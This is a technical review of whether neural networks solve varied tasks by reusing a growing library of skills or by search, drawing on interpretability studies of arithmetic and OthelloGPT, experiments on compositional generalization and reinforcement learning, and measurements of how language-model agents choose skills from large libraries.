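Search uses the whole budget when skills are not reused, and a quarter of it when each task is a pair of skills. When each task is a sequence of four skills, 10,000 tasks put no more pressure on training than ten unrelated tasks would, and search uses 0.25% of the budget.

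The table's totals are per step of a task, and the formula assumes that the model can apply x bits of search at every step. If the x bits had to cover the whole task, each step would get only x/T, and the condition would become f′(x) = K/T. With four-skill tasks, the best x would drop from 5 to 1.25.

Assuming that every sequence is a real task overstates how many tasks the library covers, because most random combinations of skills are useless. If only 1% of four-skill sequences correspond to tasks that occur, covering 10,000 tasks takes about 32 skills instead of 10. The best x is then about 16 bits, still far below the original model's optimum of 100 bits.

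### How fast the skill count could grow

No one knows K(N) for a realistic set of tasks, but its general shape matters more than its exact value. The next table gives the best x for several shapes, again with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The last column shows the number of tasks at which K reaches 200 and search uses the whole budget.

| Growth of K(N) | x at 100 tasks | x at 10,000 | x at 1 million | Search takes everything at |
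|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (no sharing) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 tasks |
| N/10 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 tasks |
| Square root of N | 5 | 50 | 100 | 40,000 tasks |
| Fourth root of N | 1.6 | 5 | 16 | 1.6 billion tasks |
| log₂ N | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 | about 10⁶⁰ tasks |
| N up to a limit of 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | never |

When each skill serves a fixed number of tasks, as in the N/10 row, reuse only delays the outcome that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The two root rows cover tasks that combine two skills and tasks that combine four. If every subset of the skills made a different task, the number of skills needed would grow logarithmically with the number of tasks, since 20 skills have about a million subsets.

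Schoolbook addition is a bounded library. A child who knows the 100 sums of two single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length, without comparing alternatives. But a bounded library won't necessarily keep pace. If K stopped growing at 500 instead of 50, search would use up the whole budget well before the library was complete.

A larger training budget raises the threshold, so the growth of K has to be compared with the growth of P. Suppose P always equals N. With two-skill tasks, search takes a quarter of the budget at any size. With four-skill tasks, its share falls from 0.25% at 10,000 tasks to 0.025% at a million. With no sharing, or with K = N/10, search still eventually takes the whole budget. The dividing line is growth as the square root of N only because f(x) was set to x², and a different search cost would move it.

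Reuse matters even more if search has a fixed overhead. With the 2,500-bit overhead considered earlier, any search is worthwhile only when K exceeds 100. That happens just above 10,000 tasks if each task uses two skills, and just above 100 million if each uses four.

A small proportion of tasks that share no skills with others can undo much of this. Suppose that 99% of tasks are four-skill sequences and the other 1% each need a skill of their own. At 10,000 tasks, the library needs about 10 shared skills and 100 single-use ones. At a million tasks, it needs about 32 shared skills and 10,000 single-use ones, so K again grows in proportion to N. The formula requires a skill for every isolated task, but a network that minimises its average loss may do badly on those tasks instead.

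### What the amended formula leaves out

The amendment counts only the resources needed to tune skills. A network must also learn to combine them so that each skill's output is usable by the next, and it may fail at a task even if it has every skill the task needs. It also has to select the right skills and apply them in the right order. If the input specifies the sequence, this may take few additional resources. If the network must store a separate sequence for every task, some of the required resources grow with N again. The network could instead try combinations until it finds the right sequence, which is a form of search.

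Sharing can also make training harder. The *Alignment Newsletter* summarises work by Tom Schaul and colleagues on what they call ray interference in reinforcement learning. When subtasks share parts of a network, an update that improves one can make another worse. An agent that performs a subtask badly may also collect little data that would help it improve. The formula does not account for these effects, because it counts every bit used for a shared skill as equally useful to all the tasks that rely on it.

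The formula also leaves out any benefit of the library to search, although reuse could help search a great deal. Suppose each skill consists of ten moves, with four options for every move. A task made of four skills then takes 40 moves, and there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of individual moves to search. With ten stored skills, there are only 10,000 possible sequences of four skills. A slowly growing library could therefore reduce the need for search and make the remaining search much faster.

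### Arithmetic with partial rules

Interpretability studies have found networks that work by combining many partial rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers swapped in internal values from other problems and found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each operation, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

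They could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. For example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain interval. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and their combined effect, rather than any single neuron, puts it ahead of the alternatives.

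Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems they apply to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer less total support, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. Training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B show that the heuristics accumulated gradually and already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do it well.

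There are 501,501 additions in which both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000, so the 3,200 neurons amount to one for every 157 problems. The operations also share neurons, since only about 45% of the important ones for each operation were unique to it. The library is much less compact when measured in parameters. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has about 12,000 parameters, so the whole set has roughly 39 million, while a plain table of the answers would take about five million bits. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the same neurons are probably also used to process other text.

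Schoolbook addition would be far more compact than either the neurons or the table, but the models could not easily use it because they received each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single unit instead of digit by digit. The researchers acknowledge that models given single digits might work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) suggests that the rules have more in common than they appear to when listed neuron by neuron. It models the network's internal representation of a number as a generalised helix. One component grows steadily with the number, while others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A number's position on the circle of 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of 2 shows whether it is even.

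Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles, and one trigonometric formula does this for every pair. On a circle of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Rules such as "the result is even" could therefore be different readings of one shared code. If so, counting each neuron as a skill would overstate K. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* discusses earlier evidence for periodic codes and treats them as one part of a more complex mechanism. Adding angles alone doesn't explain multiplication or division.

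### The rules of Othello

OthelloGPT is a clearer example of a library with a limit. In the board game Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from lists of randomly chosen legal moves, without being given the board position. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 (2024) reported that the network works out the position with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

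Some of these rules are sometimes wrong. According to one, if someone plays A4 while the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 holds the player's own disc, and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer.

Only 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Individual neurons in three of the eight layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. When the researchers disabled a pattern neuron in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move changed by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, such neurons instead lowered the probability of legal moves. The researchers suspect this helps the network spread its prediction evenly over all the legal moves, as its random training games require.

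Othello has far more positions than a network could store, but 1,036 patterns are enough to determine which moves are legal in all of them, so more varied games would not require more patterns. However, the network only had to identify legal moves, which doesn't involve comparing one move with another. The result shows how far reuse can go on a task that doesn't require search.

The network's top prediction is also illegal about 0.01% of the time, a mistake that a short program would never make. One reader doubted that the network could have learned the obvious algorithm, which updates the board after each move. A transformer finishes working out the board only in its later layers, and its earlier layers can't use that result when they process the next move. Overlapping local rules may be close to the best that such a network can do. But the study could not rule out that a compact algorithm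 exists alongside the rules.

Later work is consistent with this account but does not settle the question. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) found that early layers of an Othello network detect patterns on the board, while deeper layers track the changing moves. Either a collection of local rules or a compact procedure spread over several layers could produce that division. The arithmetic and Othello studies show that networks can rely on shared heuristics, but neither measured K(N), because neither increased the number of tasks to see how many new rules the network would need.

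### What counts as one skill

Measuring K(N) would require a definition of a single skill. With enough heuristics, one can describe any computation as a combination of them, including a tree search. This point appears even in a 2024 forum post that defends a strong version of the heuristics view. According to the same post, researchers recover simple rules more easily than complex structures, so published examples probably overstate how much networks rely on simple rules.

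One reader suggested limits that would make the idea testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others and pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Such limits also matter for the amended formula. Cutting tasks into smaller pieces makes the library look smaller, but each task then needs a longer sequence, and the formula does not count the extra length.

Readers of the same post disagreed about how GPT-4 decodes simple ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 is especially good at shifts of 13, by far the most common in its training data, which suggests a stored skill for that particular shift. But it also does better on short shifts than on long ones, which one reader took as evidence of noisy step-by-step reasoning.

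The post's author proposed that GPT-4 might have rules for moving a single letter by one place, such as a to b, and a limited ability to apply them repeatedly. Twenty-six such rules would cover all 25 possible shifts. The reader called this a general solution, and the author called it a combination of heuristics. They mostly agreed about the behaviour, but the author's version also implies that the network contains individual rules, which interpretability researchers could look for.

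### A library of services

Skills can also be spread over many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which many AI services, such as language translation and engineering design, together provide general intelligence. Some services might be agents, but the collection wouldn't have to be one. He argues that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine well-focused competencies. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies of a system, as with self-driving cars, so that the work of learning a skill is shared among them. The amended formula then applies across an industry, since each skill needs only one round of training however many tasks use it.

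Existing services can handle only the tasks that they fit, alone or in combination. For everything else, Drexler includes "the service of developing new services". This service would have to search through possible designs and keep those that perform well. The other services could then consist entirely of heuristics, because the search would happen in the system that builds them. Ordinary networks are already built this way, with gradient descent searching during training. In Drexler's scheme, however, the developer may itself be a trained model. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about diverse tasks would then apply especially strongly to that model, because developing services for any purpose is an extremely varied job.

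Drexler replies in part by separating learning from competence. A service can be highly competent without being able to learn new tasks, and improvement can happen outside any single agent, through research and development that people oversee. He also expects this research to divide into distinct tasks for specialised tools. If those tasks also share skills, the service that does the research could itself be largely a library. How much it has to search depends on how often a new task needs a new skill rather than a new combination of old ones.

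## Whether networks can recombine the skills they learn

Ten skills can form 10,000 different sequences of four. The library view assumes that a network can perform nearly all of those sequences after practising only a few. If training had to cover most of them, reuse might save parameters but would save hardly any training. Solving a task by combining skills learned in other tasks is called *composition*. Researchers test for it by withholding some combinations from training and then measuring how well the network performs them. Scores have ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the set-up.

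### From about D tasks to D^T

The most favourable result is a theorem in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The theorem covers tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which makes D^T tasks in all. Each step can use the original input and the outputs of earlier steps. In one example, the task is to translate a word from English to French, then to German, then back to French, so "butterfly" becomes "papillon", then "Schmetterling", then "papillon" again.

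According to the theorem, when a family of tasks has D operations and T steps, D × ln(100DT) training tasks drawn at random from it are enough for a learner to identify the operations in a new task with at least 98% probability. With ten operations and four steps, 83 of the 10,000 possible tasks are enough. With eight steps, the family grows to 100 million tasks, but 90 are still enough.

The learner needs few tasks because it doesn't have to see every whole sequence in advance, only each operation at each step at least once. With ten operations and four steps, there are 40 such pairs. A random task has a one-in-ten chance of containing any given pair, so the chance that 83 tasks all miss it is about 1 in 6,300. The chance that they miss at least one of the 40 pairs is below 1%.

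The theorem assumes that the training tasks are a uniform random sample, with unlimited examples of each. It also assumes that the learner is given the output of every step, and that different operations produce detectably different outputs, since otherwise no amount of data could tell them apart. For a new task, the learner also gets some worked examples, which it needs to identify which of the D^T tasks it faces. The learner in the proof is a statistical procedure that checks candidate operations against the data, so experiments are needed to test whether gradient descent finds anything equivalent.

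### Parity with and without the steps

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity problems. Each input is a string of bits, with a few positions kept secret. The answer is 1 if the bits at those positions contain an odd number of ones. The network is given several solved examples and must answer for a new string. Each set of secret positions is a separate task, so ten bits with two secret positions give 45 tasks.

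Networks that learned to give only the final answer did little better than guessing on withheld tasks, no matter how many other tasks they had trained on. Other networks learned to write down the running result after each secret position. For the string 10110 with secret positions 1, 3 and 4, they would write 1, 0, 1. With enough training tasks, these networks became almost perfect on tasks they had never seen.

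Writing out the steps changes what a network has to learn. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, a network that answers in one go must choose among 6,435 options with no visible parts in common, while one that works in steps chooses one of 15 positions seven times. About 122 training tasks were enough for the network that works in steps to exceed 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, and that number hardly changed between three secret positions (455 possible tasks) and seven. For problems with three secret positions, a simple classifier could also identify the position in use at each step from the network's internal numbers, with at least 91% accuracy. The network therefore seems to pick an operation and then apply it, as the theorem's learner does.

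In a further experiment, a network trained on a few hundred sequences of additions and multiplications could handle a family of more than 33 million. Training on a few hundred translation chains likewise covered about a million. But the number of training chains needed rose linearly with chain length, not logarithmically as the theorem predicts. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate over long chains.

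In all these experiments, the steps were either part of the task or supplied by the researchers. A developer who doesn't know how a task divides into steps cannot provide training data that includes them, and the parity result without steps shows that learning may depend heavily on such data.

### Gaps in the training tasks

Random sampling of the training tasks also mattered. With ten bits and three secret positions, there are 120 parity tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the 20 in which bit 5 was the second secret position and trained on the rest. The network scored 45.6% on the missing tasks, no better than guessing, so it could not use bit 5 at the second step even though it had often used it at the first or third. When they instead removed every task that contained both bit 4 and bit 6, the network scored 96.2% on those tasks, so it could combine positions it had never seen together.

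This suggests the network had learned each skill separately for each step. If so, a library of ten skills for four-step tasks really has 40 entries. In the amended budget model, the best amount of search for 10,000 tasks would then be 20 bits instead of 5, still well below the 100 bits needed with no sharing.

Most tests of composition use one or two ways of splitting combinations between training and testing. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) varied the split systematically, using sequences of simple functions on strings of letters. The researchers measured how far the training and test sets differed in where each function appeared and which functions it followed. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference in positions grew, even for networks that wrote out their steps. These networks were nearly perfect on new sequences of the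 length they had trained on, but did well on other lengths only when those were close to it. The researchers attribute most of the decline at other lengths to functions appearing in unfamiliar positions.

They also found a reason to distrust some of the good results for networks that answer in one go. Two different sequences can compute the same thing. For example, finding the most common letter in a word gives the same result with or without sorting the letters first. If one of these sequences is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network can pass the test without composing anything.

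Networks that answered in one go scored about 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, but 4% when none did. When six random look-up tables replaced the string functions, no two sequences were equivalent, and these networks scored exactly zero at every sequence length from two to six. Networks that wrote out their steps remained almost perfect on the same sequences. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs. Its accuracy rose substantially if training had included other programs that computed the same function, but only slightly otherwise.

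In terms of the library, the one-go networks had an entry for each overall function they had learned, so K(N) was about as large as the number of different functions. The step-by-step networks needed entries only for the six basic operations.

### More images or more combinations

Image recognition offers another test, because objects combine attributes such as colour and shape. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch on some combinations of two attributes and tested them on the rest. With three values per attribute and two training combinations for each value, the networks were close to perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unfamiliar ones. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by no more than 17%.

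Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% below that on familiar ones. Training on more combinations helped, as did adding more colours or shapes. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, networks performed at chance on the rest. With 25–75% coverage they reached 60–80% accuracy, and above 75% coverage they passed 90% on most of the datasets.

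The improvement came with a change in the network's internal code. At high coverage, the code for a red square was close to a "red" part plus a "square" part. The codes for a red square and a red circle then differ in the same way as those for a blue square and a blue circle, so the network can recognise a blue square without having seen one. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network with such a code needs only two combinations per value, such as red, to classify all the others correctly. The codes of large pretrained vision models such as CLIP were only partly additive. These models beat the networks trained from scratch, but they too did better when the classifier trained on top of them saw more combinations.

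The proof is encouraging for the library view, but the experiments are much less so. If a network must train on three-quarters of all combinations before it develops an additive code, the amount of training still grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

That fraction may shrink as task families get larger. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks, with no special structure for composition, on tasks from families of up to about a million. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set, and the network received a description of the combination. The number of training tasks needed for good performance on unseen combinations grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. In some runs the researchers withheld 99% or more of the tasks from training, and generalization still improved as the family grew. Larger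 networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorize.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. This supports the amended budget model's central assumption that storage should depend on skills, not tasks. The researchers leave open when gradient descent is guaranteed to find such a compact solution, though it often did in their experiments.

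Coverage still mattered in these large families. Performance did not suffer when a few modules appeared unusually often, but it dropped noticeably when a few appeared rarely. It also dropped when the modules fell into separate groups that training never mixed. In that case the training data are consistent with several families, so the network cannot learn from them how a module from one group should combine with a module from another.

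### Combining skills in language

The best-known theory of how language models combine skills comes from Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, who argued in 2023 that a passage of text usually draws on several skills at once. A model that gets better at predicting text should therefore become competent at small groups of skills ("tuples") as well as at single skills. This could happen even though no training set contains most of the possible groups.

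Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, measures how well language models combine skills. The examiner picks a few skills at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or a particular kind of argument, and asks the model for a short text that displays them all. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million sets of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen a given set before. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time. Later work used the same approach to generate training data, and models trained on texts that combined a few skills improved at combining more.

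These results are hard to interpret, because nobody knows which combinations were in a language model's original training data. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, point out that the extra training may have drawn out an ability the model already had. In more recent studies, researchers try to rule this out by teaching models skills they could not have learned before.

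### Reinforcement learning on known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then trained it further in several ways on some of the functions, with the definitions hidden, and tested it on combinations of the others.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
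|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation of correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

A model that scored about 90% on single functions could hardly combine them, and in more than half of its answers to three-function problems it ignored the combination. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, it never did so, and most of its remaining mistakes came from getting a single function wrong. Its accuracy on problems combining four functions rose from 1% to 15%, although it had never trained on more than two at once.

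Yuan and colleagues found that part of what the model learned carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic arithmetic skills for Countdown scored about 17% on three-number puzzles. Training on both single and paired string functions raised this to 35%, with no further practice at Countdown. A model without the basic Countdown skills did not improve with the same training.

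In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on Countdown. The model learned to reuse parts of calculations in arrangements it had not practised and in puzzles with more numbers. It remained weak when the longer part of the calculation was on the right, as in 20 − (8 ÷ (5 − 1)). Some ways of combining skills are therefore harder than others, even when the number of operations is the same.

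Combining skills can also add new ones to the library. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at the basic steps, then began merging sequences of them into single moves that it reused on other problems. Each merged move adds an entry to the library but shortens every solution that uses it. Training by imitation, by contrast, produced many invalid shortcuts.

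### Where recombination fails

Ma and Anand got much worse results on a task that looks similar. They used a small programming language with 119 basic operations on coloured grids, such as rotating, recolouring and cropping. Given three pairs of input and output grids, the model had to write a program that turns each input into its output. Qwen3-8B could not do this at all before training.

The researchers trained the model on 450 single-operation programs, plus a varying number of depth-two programs, which nest one operation inside another. Without any depth-two programs in training, it solved no new ones. With 250, it solved 33.6%, counting a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. The successes covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, so the model was not simply repeating a few pairs. Yet it solved 69% of the problems whose outer operation was "canvas" and none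 whose outer operation was "crop" or "subgrid", so a library can contain skills that work alone but fail when combined with others.

The examples also had to require composition. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as turning it by 180 degrees, so an example built from two flips can teach a model to look for a single operation. Training on a hundred depth-two programs with no such shortcut brought the success rate to 18.3%, while training on a hundred that reduced to one operation left it at 1% or less. Even with programs without shortcuts, poorly chosen grids cut the rate to 6.9%, because a simpler program could also explain the examples. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar problem with tests, but here the shortcuts interfere with training.

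Reinforcement learning hardly helped. It produced essentially no composition in a model that knew only single operations. In a model that had seen depth-two programs, it made correct answers slightly more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 512 attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, however, its advantage on harder problems grew with the number of attempts. Training on 250 depth-two programs also carried over little to longer ones, as the model then solved only 2.2% of depth-three problems.

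One likely reason for the disagreement is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. The string model could solve some pairs before it trained on them. Ma and Anand's model, when it knew only single operations, produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 depth-two problems, so there was nothing to reinforce. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the model had first studied two-part worked examples. Without those examples, the training had no effect, even though the model had all the separate skills.

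The tasks also differ in whether the model is told what to combine. Yuan's prompts name the functions and give their order, whereas Ma and Anand's model has to discover both from the grids. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) identifies a similar difficulty when models learn from examples in the prompt, because they have to recognise that the task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. A model may therefore be good at carrying out combinations but poor at finding them.

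In two 2025 studies, models combined programming skills more successfully than mathematical ones. *OMEGA* used reinforcement learning to teach pairs of mathematical skills separately, often reaching over 69% on each, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* did the same with programs that simulate moving objects, and its model solved 60–70% of unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two simulations by joining their code, while a mathematical problem may need a third skill, a new idea that connects the two.

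Practice at combining problems seems to carry over to longer chains when the connection between the problems is simple. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on separate skills improves the combinations. Developers who train each skill only in isolation may therefore end up with a model that cannot use its library of skills.

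### How errors accumulate

Even a model that combines skills correctly has to get every step right. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a four-step task succeeds 96% of the time (0.99⁴), and a 50-step task only 61%. Raising the 50-step success rate to 95% would require cutting the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.1%.

A smaller library needs longer sequences to cover the same number of tasks, and longer sequences fail more often. Ten skills in sequences of four cover 10,000 tasks with a failure rate of 4%. Two skills would need sequences of about 14 to cover as many, and at the same reliability per step the failure rate would be 13%. The failure rate is higher still if one of the ten skills never works in combination, like "crop" in Ma and Anand's experiment, because about a third of the four-step sequences contain it and fail.

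Real errors need not be independent or equally likely at every step. If they were in Yuan's experiment, 64% accuracy on two functions would mean 80% on each, and the model would have scored 51% on three functions and 41% on four. It scored 27% and about 15%. Some of the functions make later steps harder. For example, one puts a mark on either side of every character, which triples the length of the string.

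Errors matter less if the model can notice and repair them. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, steps that were 99% reliable become 99.9% reliable, and the 50-step task succeeds 95% of the time. But a model that checks its work and tries again is comparing alternatives, so some of the library's reliability would then come from search.

### What keeps K(N) small in practice

The number of skills a network needs depends on how it learns its tasks as well as on the tasks. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, each a sequence of four operations chosen from ten. A network that learns only from final answers may need close to 10,000 skills, unless many of the sequences compute the same function. A network that learns the individual steps needs 40 if it must learn each operation separately for each position, and ten if it can use an operation in any position.

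The experiments suggest that a network reaches the lower figures when its training shows intermediate steps, or at least rewards successful combinations, and when each skill appears often, in different positions and alongside different skills. Some of the training tasks must also require more than one skill. Computer code is favourable in several of these respects because programs call the same functions in many places and developers can check the result of each call. Much ordinary text records conclusions without the steps that led to them, so it may give a model many examples of a combined task but few chances to learn its parts.

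None of this helps when a combination needs its own connecting idea, as in *OMEGA*. If no two tasks share such an idea, each of these tasks adds a skill to the library, and even a small fraction of them makes K(N) grow in proportion to N, as with the isolated tasks in the amended budget model.

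## The cost of choosing from a growing library

A model that has every skill a task needs must still work out the task's *recipe*, meaning which skills to use and in what order. When tasks share skills, the model has fewer to learn, but each task still has its own recipe, so part of the problem shifts from learning skills to choosing among them.

### Forty bits per task

Suppose a library has 1,000 skills and every task is a sequence of four. There are 1,000⁴ = 10¹² possible sequences, so specifying one takes log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits. Storing the sequences for a million tasks therefore takes about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters occupies 2,000 megabytes, so the sequences would fill 0.25% of that space.

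Each recipe is small, but the space recipes take grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the library stops growing. A library of 1,000 skills at 1,000 bits each takes a million bits, and the recipes take more than that once there are over 25,000 tasks. Without sharing, a million tasks of four 1,000-bit steps would take 4 billion bits, compared with 41 million for the library and recipes together. Reuse makes the total about a hundred times smaller in this example, but the total still grows linearly. In the amended budget model, linear growth only postpones the point at which search takes over.

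Recipes take less space if skills combine in regular ways. If only eight skills could plausibly come next at each step, a four-step recipe would need three bits per step, or 12 in all. The model doesn't have to store a recipe when the input provides it, as Yuan and colleagues' prompts did by listing the functions in order.

### Tasks without a stored recipe

A model has no stored procedure for a task that didn't appear in its training, so it has to infer one if the input doesn't provide one.

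One way to choose skills is with a learned selector, which maps task features directly to a choice. The selector is itself a heuristic, and it does not have to grow with the number of tasks. A table that scores how well each of 1,000 skills follows each of the others has about a million entries, whether the model handles a thousand tasks or a billion. Routers in mixture-of-experts networks also use learned scores to choose experts.

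The other way is to search over combinations. Trying all 10¹² sequences at a million per second would take eleven and a half days, and the model would also need a way to recognise the right one. A selector can make this feasible by shortlisting a few skills for each step. Shortlisting eight per step leaves only 4,096 sequences to try. If each shortlist contains the right skill 95% of the time, the right sequence is among them 81% of the time. A selector that picked only one skill per step, and was right 80% of the time, would get the whole sequence right only 41% of the time.

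In Ma and Anand's grid puzzles, 119 operations make 14,161 ordered pairs, so 64 random guesses would include a particular pair less than 0.5% of the time. The trained model solved about a third of new problems in that many attempts. It seems to have learned a good deal about which operations to try, but it still benefited from trying many.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument can therefore apply to recipes as well. If features of a new task reliably indicate which skills it needs, a selector can choose them without search. Otherwise, the model has to compare combinations of skills, and the number of combinations grows with the library.

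### One skill from a list

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) measured how well language models pick a skill as the library grows. Li first replaced teams of three or four specialised agents with a single GPT-4o-mini that had the corresponding skills. Accuracy was about the same, and the single agent used 54% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models read and write).

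To test larger libraries, Li wrote 200 short skill descriptions in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a list of 5 to 200 skills and a request that called for one of them, and had to reply with that skill's identifier. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

Leaving aside a separate term for similarity between skills, Li fitted the results with the formula

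accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ)

where S is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with few skills, κ is the library size at which accuracy halves, and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was 92 and γ was 1.72. Li describes the decline as a phase transition, but the fitted curve is fairly gradual, passing through about 72% at 50 skills and 45% at 100.

Much of the loss in accuracy came from similar skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes with 20 distinct skills. When the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as "calculate sum" and "compute average", accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. When each of ten skills had two look-alikes, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Longer instructions for carrying out each skill made no clear difference.

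The full set of 200 skills consists of 40 categories with five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20%, which is about what both models scored. The low scores may therefore be due more to near-duplicate skills than to the size of the library.

Li also tried a two-stage choice, in which the model picks a group of skills and then one skill from that group. With up to 120 skills in groups of three, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from 63% to 72%. Some of the mistakes it prevented might have been harmless, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Sum Numbers" and only one counted as correct. But grouping also reduces the number of options a model has to consider, from 1,000 to about 64 if 1,000 skills are split into 32 groups, though the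 model can't recover if it picks the wrong group.

### Skills that agents never open

Since late 2025, developers have given AI agents libraries of *agent skills*, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for jobs such as editing a spreadsheet. The agent sees a list of skill names and descriptions and opens a full file only if it seems relevant. One public collection grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in under three weeks in early 2026.

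Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested what happens to agents as such libraries grow. They took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies the skills each task needs, and added up to 10,000 irrelevant skills. The main experiments used three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. This table shows the share of tasks solved within three runs, averaged across the models.

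| Skills available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.2% |
| Only the needed skills | 51.6% |
| The needed skills and 1,000 others | 38.6% |
| The same library, with a separate selection step | 51.6% |

Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills to the library removed more than half of its benefit, and a separate selection step restored it. In that step, a model read the task and the full list of skills and chose up to five, and the agent saw only those.

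Agents mostly opened too few skills and rarely opened the wrong ones. The share of needed skills that they opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and in about half of the runs they opened none. The share was lowest for tasks that needed at least four skills, where composition matters most, falling from 58.8% to 14.8%.

The same models were also asked only to choose skills, without doing the task. They identified 98.4% of the needed skills when the library contained nothing else and 73.9% when it contained 1,000 others, so choosing did get harder as the library grew. GLM-5 still identified 82.5% in the larger library, while extending Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini to 1,000 skills gives less than 2%. The models were newer than GPT-4o-mini and the added skills were not look-alikes, so the limit of around 90 skills does not apply generally.

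Liu and colleagues traced the failure to the skill descriptions. In a subset of ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant entries with meaningless text of about the same length raised the share of needed skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main problem. When agents were told to consider their skills first, the share rose only to 44.6%. In one run, GLM-5 planned to open three skills for a cruise-control task, opened one, and failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that during a task each description acts as another instruction to monitor ("load this skill when..."), which competes with the work.

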